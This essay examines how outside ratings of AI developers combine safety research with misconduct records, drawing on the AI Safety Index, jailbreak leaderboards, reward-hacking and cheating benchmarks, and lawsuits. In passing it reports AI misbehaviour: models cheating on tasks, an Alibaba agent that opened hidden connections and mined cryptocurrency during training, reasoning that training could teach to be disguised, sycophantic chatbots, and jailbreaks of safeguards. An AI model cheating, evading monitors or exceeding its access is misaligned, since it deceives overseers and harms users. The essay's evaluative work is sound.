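# Rating AI developers' safety records: combining technical achievement with documented misconduct

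## What these ratings measure and who produces them

A safety rating of an AI developer is an outside judgment, usually a grade, percentage or ranking, of how responsibly the company builds and releases its AI systems. Developers here are companies that train and release advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. Nonprofits, university researchers and at least one individual have published such ratings since 2023, based mostly on public documents.

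These ratings consider both technical achievement and misconduct. Technical achievement means the safety research, testing and safeguards that a rater credits to a developer, and excludes skill at building powerful models unless the rating includes it. The misconduct record consists of the documented harms, broken commitments, legal findings and retaliation that a rater attributes to a developer or its leader, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. If a company does well on achievement and badly on conduct, a rater who wants to publish one grade has to decide how far the research makes up for the harm.

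Anthropic is the clearest current example. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. The index counts each company's publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba Cloud four. The Institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Its panel of seven outside experts also gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine developers, but only a C+.

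The same report contains serious complaints against the company. On February 28, 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The Washington Post's reporting suggested that Anthropic's model Claude, which the US military used through a targeting system called Maven, may have played a part in choosing the target. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human still made the final decision. The military's investigation was still open when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

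The other complaint is that Anthropic weakened a safety promise. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling its models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2026 it dropped that commitment and now promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. One of the Institute's reviewers answered that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The evidence is much firmer than in the Minab case because both versions of the promise are in Anthropic's own documents.

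A reader deciding whether to believe an AI company's safety claims, a regulator deciding how closely to watch it, and an engineer with a job offer from it all need to know whether its research outweighs the complaints against it, and how to weigh one against the other.

### The parts of a rating

An indicator is a single item on which a rater assesses a developer, such as its incident record. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, including rewards for outsiders who find security flaws and military use of the company's models. A domain is a group of indicators that receives one grade, and the Index has six. A weight is the share of the final score that an indicator or domain can contribute. The combining rule is the method for turning several scores into one, such as averaging them.

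Suppose a rating has just two indicators, safety research and incident record, each marked from 0 to 4. Developer A gets 4 for research and 1 for incidents. Developer B gets 2.5 for both. A plain average puts them level:

- A: (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5
- B: (2.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.5

The ranking can change without either company doing anything different. If the rater instead puts 70 percent of the weight on research, A rises to 3.1 and ranks above B. With 70 percent on incidents, A drops to 1.9 and ranks below it. A rater could also use each developer's lowest mark as its score, which gives A 1 and leaves B at 2.5.

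A combining rule allows compensation if a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another. In a weighted average with weight *w* on research and 1 − *w* on incidents, one extra point for research cancels *w* / (1 − *w*) lost points for incidents. At equal weights, it cancels one point. At 70 percent on research, it cancels about 2.3, which a rater who chose the weights casually may not have intended. Using the lowest mark as the overall score allows no compensation, so a developer whose lowest mark is for incidents can't raise its score by publishing more research.

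### Rating a model, a company or a leader

Judging the safety of Claude requires different evidence from judging the safety of Anthropic, and the answers can differ, though people often talk about the two as if they were the same.

A model rating measures how a particular AI system behaves in tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker launched by the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model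 processes. A grade for Google based on these results would therefore depend on which model and hazard were chosen.

A company rating covers matters that model tests cannot settle, such as whether employees can safely report a danger or what the company did after someone was harmed. It is therefore a weak guide to products, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the Index scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

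Raters must also decide which products and harms to attribute to a company, and developers dispute these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google DeepMind includes a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become dependent on a chatbot from Character.AI, a startup that former Google employees founded. The boy's mother called Google a co-creator of the product. Google replied that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models, and the parties settled in 2026. Mistral, which came last in the Index, publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others can run and alter them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the Index penalizes this open approach, because the businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can add the safety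 controls they need. That is a fair point about harms that arise from customers' use of the models, but it does less to explain a missing safety framework, which Mistral could publish whatever its customers do.

A leader rating concerns one person's statements and decisions, which may differ from the company's. The Index reviewers saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, conveys in public about AI risk and how Google behaves politically. They also noted that xAI had been largely silent on policy apart from Elon Musk's individual support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a company's grade as a rating of its chief executive, or the reverse.

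### Four kinds of rating

The published ratings differ mainly in what raises or lowers a developer's score. The AI Safety Index's reviewers assign letter grades based on a mix of research output, policies, test results, lawsuits and whistleblower cases.

Other raters score companies' practices. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were still much better than nothing.

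Narrower ratings score whether companies keep their commitments or disclose what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked 16 companies against promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. (Six companies made a separate set of promises in September 2026, in the agreement described in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.) The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research center first published in October 2023, scores how much developers reveal about their models.

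In their study of the White House promises, Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies had deliberately published, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because each company then controls its own score. It also means that a newspaper investigation into misconduct could not have lowered a company's score.

Dossiers do not score companies. The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups released in June 2025, collects what the groups called documented concerns about governance, leadership integrity and culture at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). It draws on more than 200 sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* pairs each statement by a company or its leader with a later action that appears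 to contradict it.

| Kind | Examples | What the compiler examines | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed grade | AI Safety Index | Research, testing, policies, governance, harms | Letter grades and an overall score |
| Practices | AI Lab Watch, SaferAI | Safety work and published frameworks | Scores or rankings |
| Commitments or disclosure | White House commitments study, Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies publish about their own conduct and models | Scores |
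| Dossier | The OpenAI Files, Artificial Guarantees | Alleged misconduct and contradictions | Documented entries, no score |

Few of these ratings combine achievement and misconduct in one number. The AI Safety Index comes closest. It counts research publications under Existential Safety, the treatment of whistleblowers under Governance and Accountability, and incidents and military work under Current Harms. The Institute added the incident and military indicators for the July 2026 edition. Current Harms itself combines test results and misconduct in a single letter grade. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmark scores, and documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had tested well. Still, only a handful of the Index's 37 indicators deal directly with past misconduct, and most concern practices and disclosures.

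When two of these ratings agree about a developer, it may be partly because they share evidence or a method. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, though the Institute's own panel did the grading. The Institute also extended Stein-Perlman's list of publications to later work and more companies to produce the count that puts Anthropic first. Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

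Several producers of these ratings also campaign. Axios pointed out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. When announcing The OpenAI Files, the head of The Tech Oversight Project urged lawmakers to be wary of OpenAI. Campaigners' evidence may be sound, but their commitments are likely to influence which facts they look for. A dossier that doesn't record good conduct also can't show whether a company has behaved well.

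### Blame for the past and forecasts of conduct

A rater can use the same facts to assign credit and blame for what a developer has done or to predict what it will do next. Many choices in building a rating, such as how long an old offense should count, depend on which of these the rater is trying to do.

The Index's record on OpenAI includes a 2026 attack in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the conversations and recommended telling the police, but the company allegedly rejected the recommendation. It said at first that the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. After the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized publicly, and OpenAI promised more flexible criteria for police referrals and a direct contact for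 Canadian law enforcement. A rating meant to assign blame would count the decision not to call the police whatever came afterward, while a forecast would depend heavily on whether the new procedures work, and an announcement is weak evidence of that. For example, xAI said in January 2026 that it had stopped its Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but investigators later found that users could still make such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X.

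A lack of reported misconduct also means different things for blame and for prediction. The Institute's reviewers had no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That gives no grounds for blaming the companies for retaliation, but it is weak evidence of how they will behave, because none of the three has published a whistleblowing policy and outsiders might never hear of a case. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reports, and all three companies received an F for governance.

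How much blame Anthropic deserves for abandoning its pledge depends on whether its reasons were good. A forecaster doesn't need to judge those reasons. Anthropic now says it will hold back only while it believes it is well ahead, so nobody should count on it to pause when a rival is close.

The AI Safety Index serves both purposes. Its Current Harms domain covers outcomes that have already occurred, its Existential Safety domain covers preparation for systems that do not yet exist, and the overall grade averages these with the other domains. The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies, which involves credit and blame, and to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments, which is closer to forecasting. A regulator setting a penalty for a past failure, or deciding whether to trust the same company with its next release, would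 have to separate the relevant part from the overall grade.

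## Deciding what counts as technical achievement

A rater can judge a developer's technical safety work by the research it publishes, the tests it runs before releasing a model, the help it gives outside researchers, or how its released models behave. Few developers do equally well on all of these, so the choice of measure affects the ranking before the rater considers any misconduct.

### Published research

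The Future of Life Institute counts AI developers' safety papers, and Anthropic leads with 46. The count includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Tests for dangerous abilities qualify, as do studies of what happens inside a model and methods for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors. The Institute excludes capability-focused research, papers on false statements by chatbots, and model cards, which are the reports developers issue with new models.

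The Institute lists and counts the papers but does not judge them individually, so a minor result adds as much to the total as a major one. Reviewers later see the totals and give each company one grade for the Existential Safety domain. That grade also covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside researchers. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each part.

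The grades in the July 2026 edition did not closely match the number of papers each developer had published. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, although Anthropic had published 18 more papers. Google DeepMind, with 40, got a D. Meta, with nine, got an F, as did four developers with none. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three developers and ranked them above the rest only for their research records and their support for outsiders. But one reviewer doubted the value of interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings and a dominant approach in that research, arguing that it can detect a problem without preventing it.

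The ranking by papers also depends on the years a rater includes. From 2023 through 2024, Google DeepMind published 24 papers on the list, Anthropic 18 and OpenAI 14. From January 2025 through May 2026, Anthropic published 28, Google DeepMind 16 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the later period.

Some safety work never appears as a paper. Z.ai has no papers on the list, yet the reviewers credited it with safety research built into its products. OpenAI told the Institute that its system cards (its name for model cards) now include research on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. In one update, it described accidentally grading that reasoning while training some released models, which could have taught them to disguise it. OpenAI said it fixed the error and found no clear sign of damage. Outsiders can learn a good deal from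 such a disclosure, but a developer gets no credit for it in a count that excludes model cards.

### Tests before release

The Index grades dangerous-capability testing under Risk Assessment. Reviewers look at whether a developer checked its model for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or copying itself without human help, and how hard it tried to bring them out, for example by testing a version that doesn't refuse requests. They also consider whether outsiders took part in the testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for a broader range of dangers and used more varied outside testers.

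A good grade here means that the developer checked its model carefully for dangers, whether or not the model turned out to be safe. A developer with a fairly harmless model could fail because it never checked. The grade also depends on which dangers the companies choose to test for. One reviewer complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discuss how they pick the risks. None of them had run a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm) on its flagship model.

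Outside testing also has weaknesses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside tests of its model finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company. If the model had been dangerous to use internally, those tests would have come too late.

### Support for outside researchers

Academics and independent researchers often lack the money or access to study the most advanced models, so the Index credits developers for offering them mentoring, funding and privileged access. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentors, and usually gives approved researchers $1,000 in credits for using its models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits and has committed $7.5 million to an independent research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The entry for Google DeepMind lists a fund that distributes $5 million to $15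 million a year. The Index reports finding no mentoring or grant program at Meta, though Meta gave outside evaluators early access to versions of its Muse Spark model. It reports finding no support for outside researchers at xAI.

This indicator measures what a developer offers and captures little of what researchers achieve with it. It is also awkward to apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which release their model weights. The Institute treats such a release as deep access in practice, since anyone can study the model. DeepSeek even publishes snapshots from partway through training. But anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and another of the Institute's indicators measures whether developers prevent that. Releasing weights can therefore earn a developer credit in one domain and lose it credit in another. That seems right to me as a description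 of open release, though a rater should be aware of it.

### How released models behave

Tests of released models come closest to measuring what users and the public encounter. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced one such measure in *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. It combines five evaluations into a score for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The score is an average that gives more weight to refusals.

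One of the five evaluations adapts Scale AI's FORTRESS, a set of more than 1,000 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, but reports the two results separately and ranks models by their results on the harmful prompts. Readers of the leaderboard can therefore see whether a model is safe because it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or because it refuses too much, which a single average would hide.

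Artificial Analysis limited its first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias and manipulation, because the right response to them is a matter of judgment, and privacy, because the right response depends on context. It tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This reflects what a determined wrongdoer could do with each, but a closed model's score may include protections that are not part of the model.

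FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, tested only whether safeguards hold under attack. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports how many universal jailbreaks it found in four leading models, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. It found 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two, FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without success, which shows that an attack would be expensive to find, though one may still exist. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also set a minimum standard based entirely on defenses that other developers already use, so it is hard to argue that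 the standard is impossible to meet.

Gray Swan's tracker, which iAfrica reported on December 2, covers a wider range of behavior, including the reward hacking and prompt injection already described. Open-weight models did worst overall. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives more of the reward hacking results, which come from 25 scenarios. OpenAI models took the first four places, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came next at 4.1 percent. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because AI agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary day's work.

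Gray Swan sells security services to companies that it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. These ties don't show that OpenAI's first place is undeserved, and Google did badly despite being a client. Gray Swan (2026) says that leading developers use its benchmarks in their own testing before release, so some may have practiced on similar tests.

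### Whether the measures agree

The table compares the four developers for which both FAR.AI and Gray Swan published results. The models differ because the tests took place months apart.

| Developer | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Universal jailbreaks found by FAR.AI | Reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
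| Google DeepMind | 40 | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 28 | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| xAI | 0 | 448 (Grok 4.5) | 10% or more (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic does well on every measure here, and xAI does badly on all of them. Whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on what a rater counts. Google DeepMind has published far more safety research than OpenAI, but its models did much worse than OpenAI's in both of these tests. Google's newest models did come first on prompt injection.

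Even two tests of cheating can rank developers differently. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety that records how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as looking up a hidden answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75 percent and Grok at 78. Since Muse Spark came second, any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least as often as it did, yet OpenAI took the top four places in Gray Swan's test. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, said that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap between the two rankings.

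I don't expect ratings based on papers to closely match ratings based on model tests. A paper on controlling future systems may not make this year's chatbot any safer, and a developer can protect its products using methods that others published. A rater who averages the two is combining a contribution to public knowledge with a measure of product quality, and should be able to explain why the result is meaningful.

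### Safety scores and general capability

A model may also get a better safety score because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They applied principal component analysis to the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests to find the single score that best summarized the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

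Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A model that knows more and reasons better tends to do better on multiple-choice questions about ethics or common misconceptions, whether or not its developer has done anything for safety. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Other benchmarks behaved differently. On tests of hazardous knowledge, for example, more capable models generally looked less safe because they knew more. The paper recommended reporting each benchmark's correlation with capability and favoring benchmarks that measure something separate from it.

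*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika et al., 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. A model that states a false belief it holds is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

The 2026 results also suggest that capability does not fully explain safety performance. The four models FAR.AI tested were all among the leading systems of their time, yet two failed hundreds of times and two did not fail at all. Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation for Gray Swan's results, because GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's strongest public model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its measure of general intelligence, and other raters could do the same. If a developer's safety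 score is no better than its models' capability would predict, the rater has little reason to count it as a separate achievement.

This matters for the AI Safety Index, whose Current Harms grade rests partly on benchmark scores. Its reviewers were already wary of these scores, and some said that passing the benchmarks showed little more than basic functionality.

### Research that also speeds up capabilities

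Some safety research makes AI more useful, and so may hasten the dangers it is meant to prevent. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

From the start, the method's benefits to safety and usefulness were hard to separate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it made GPT-3 more truthful and less toxic. They also found people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success later in 2022 set off a surge of investment in AI.

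Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano argued that training a model on human judgments of its behavior is the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study where it fails. Christiano thought the work had little effect on the pace of AI, because training models to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well and companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. In Christiano's view, holding it back might have been harmful, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change. Christiano rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on safety.

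Critics, including Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought this understated the commercial effect. In their view, RLHF helped turn an impressive but awkward technology into a product millions of people wanted, and the money that followed sped up the whole field. The OpenAI study partly supports them, since people preferred its feedback-trained models to models trained only to imitate human answers. But the disagreement depends mainly on how soon another company would have released something similar, which no experiment can settle.

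Another, newer complaint is that training for approval creates safety problems of its own, even when it works as designed. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that in cases of suicide and psychosis linked to chatbots, alignment may be "working 'too well'", because the models flatter users and go along with them.

A rater can assess RLHF research without deciding whether RLHF was good for the world. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed judging safety research by whether it improves safety relative to general capability. By that test, a developer would earn credit for showing that a method makes a model safer than an equally capable one without it. An RLHF paper that mainly reports happier users would not qualify. The test misses the indirect effects that worry the critics most, such as investment attracted by a better product. I think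 that is acceptable, because a rater who tried to include those effects would mostly be guessing.

### Allowing for a developer's size

A large company can publish more papers than a small one while caring less about safety. Dividing by the number of safety researchers would correct for this, and it could easily change the order. Anthropic has published about 1.6 times as many papers on the Institute's list as OpenAI and 1.15 times as many as Google DeepMind, so it would fall behind either company if its safety team had been larger than theirs by more than that ratio over the period. Alibaba Cloud, with four papers, would match Anthropic's rate only if its safety team were less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's. The four developers with no papers would still have a rate of zero.

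Numbers on safety staffing are hard to get. The Institute's survey covers safety practices and teams, but four of the nine companies did not answer it. Companies could also disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. Someone who builds filters against misuse might sit in a product team at one developer and a safety team at another.

Share of spending has a similar problem. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. A rater who credited the announcement would have given OpenAI a high score for resources that, by that account, it did not provide. Actual spending would be a better basis, but companies rarely publish it in enough detail.

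Even with good figures, total output and output relative to size would measure different things. If the purpose is to credit companies for what they have added to public knowledge, totals are appropriate, because a useful paper is just as useful when it comes from a rich company. Share of spending is a better measure of how much a company is willing to give up for safety. By that standard, a $15 million research fund is a small effort for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, even though the fund may pay for more outside research than a smaller developer could afford.

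## Establishing a misconduct record

Developers publish their own safety research, so a rater can find it easily. Evidence of misconduct is scattered across court filings, press reports, regulators' statements and company disclosures, and developers dispute much of it. For each entry in the record, a rater has to classify the conduct, grade the evidence, judge how responsible the developer was, rate the harm, note how the developer responded, and allow for how many people use its products.

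Most of the examples below come from the AI Safety Index's sheet on major safety incidents, and several of the cases have had new developments since the Future of Life Institute compiled it.

### What belongs in the record

The sheet covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused serious harm or could have done so, and not all of them involve misconduct. Mistral's entry describes hackers who stole 450 repositories of its source code and training data. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it did not affect core systems or user data. A company that is hacked has not necessarily done anything wrong. By contrast, the security firm Wiz found that one of DeepSeek's databases, with more than a million records including users' chats, was open to anyone on the internet without a password.

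Harm can come from outsiders who misuse a product, or from a developer's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, and a few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail. In South Korea, prosecutors allege that a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal combinations of alcohol and sedatives before serving spiked drinks to three men, two of whom died. In both cases an outsider chose to do harm, and the developer is at fault only to the extent that it could reasonably have prevented it.

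Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A Texas couple are suing OpenAI over the death of their 19-year-old son, who they say took a fatal combination of drugs after ChatGPT told him it was safe. They also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since updated the version he used. If the parents can prove that OpenAI removed the safeguards, the case is about a decision the company made as well as a chatbot's mistake.

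To record wrongdoing as deliberate, a rater needs evidence of what the company knew and intended. The clearest recent finding of intent has little to do with AI. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, jurors decided that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy and misinformation. A rater who counts this finding must also search the non-AI businesses of Google and Alibaba. Older and larger companies will then tend to have longer records than AI startups, because they have done more things that someone could sue over.

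An incident can move from one category to another. When X users used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, xAI at first blamed the users who asked for illegal images. That explanation might have been adequate for the first few hours, but it became less convincing once the company knew what was happening and Grok could still do it.

### The evidence ladder

A rater can grade the evidence for each entry on a five-level scale, from an unsupported allegation to an admission by the company.

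| Level | What it establishes | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Someone has made the claim | Claude's reported link to the Minab school strike | Pentagon inquiry unpublished; Anthropic says it does not know how the military used Claude |
| Lawsuit | Someone has made the claim formally, and a court may test it | Wrongful-death suits against OpenAI | Pending; OpenAI denies causing the deaths |
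| Settlement | The parties ended the case | Character.AI and Google | Settled in January; terms not released at the time |
| Regulator's or jury's finding | An official body weighed the evidence and decided | New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta | $375 million verdict, then a further $567 million; Meta says it will appeal |
| Company admission | The company confirms facts that count against it | Alibaba's agent incident | Alibaba's researchers published it themselves |

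Lawsuits are easy to overcount. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, December 1, 2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in California. Eight state attorneys general had also sued the company on October 14, following Florida in June. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. A rater who treats the eight complaints as independent evidence would therefore count much of the same argument eight times.

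The suits also vary in strength. One plaintiff, James Gates, says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, have chat logs that they say show ChatGPT validating his self-destructive thoughts. They later accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct, citing internal policy documents as evidence that it chose to remove safety protocols. OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

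A settlement is often little better evidence of misconduct than the lawsuit it ends. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case over the 14-year-old's suicide and four other cases. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not immediately available. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and painful even if it won. Unless the terms include an admission, a rater could reasonably give a settlement the same weight as a lawsuit. Google also faces a suit over its own product from a father who says Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times.

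A verdict carries more weight, but only on the question the jury answered. In March 2026 jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, they set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million. In August a judge found that the platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports Meta's statement that it works hard to keep people safe and remains "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

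The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. The Index's entry pairs the verdict with a separate claim about AI, from court filings unsealed in January, that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use chatbots for romantic and sexual purposes despite warnings from Meta's staff. Meta said the state had cherry-picked documents, and before the trial it asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The judge's August order limits how chatbots can interact with children, but a rater should still find out what the jurors heard about chatbots before treating their verdict as a finding about Meta's AI. Until then, the verdict is strong evidence about social media, and the chatbot claim remains an allegation.

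Of the five entries, Alibaba's has the firmest evidence and probably involves the least harm. While its researchers were training an experimental agent called ROME, the system began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper, so nobody outside the company had to prove it happened. However, such an admission establishes only what the company chose to disclose, and the Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies report about themselves.

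The Grok incident is hard to place on the ladder because what happened is much clearer than whether it was illegal. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. The fix that xAI announced in January implies that its Grok account on X could make such images. But no regulator in Britain or the EU has yet ruled on whether anyone broke the law. Ofcom, the British media regulator, said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X failed, X can respond before a final decision. The European Commission is also investigating, and on December 3 *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated that inquiry as a test of enforcement. Three teenagers filed a class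 action against xAI in March.

A single level for Grok would therefore mislead. It is better to grade separately whether the event happened and whether the developer was at fault. Grok would rank near the top of the ladder on the first question and alongside the OpenAI lawsuits on the second. The Minab strike also calls for two grades, because nobody doubts that a missile hit the school and the dispute is entirely over what Claude had to do with it.

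### Deciding who was responsible

Several organizations had a part in the Minab strike. In September, Bloomberg reconstructed the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry from officials' accounts, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarizes its findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the site as a military facility. According to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, staff entered the site into Maven with that classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the AI.

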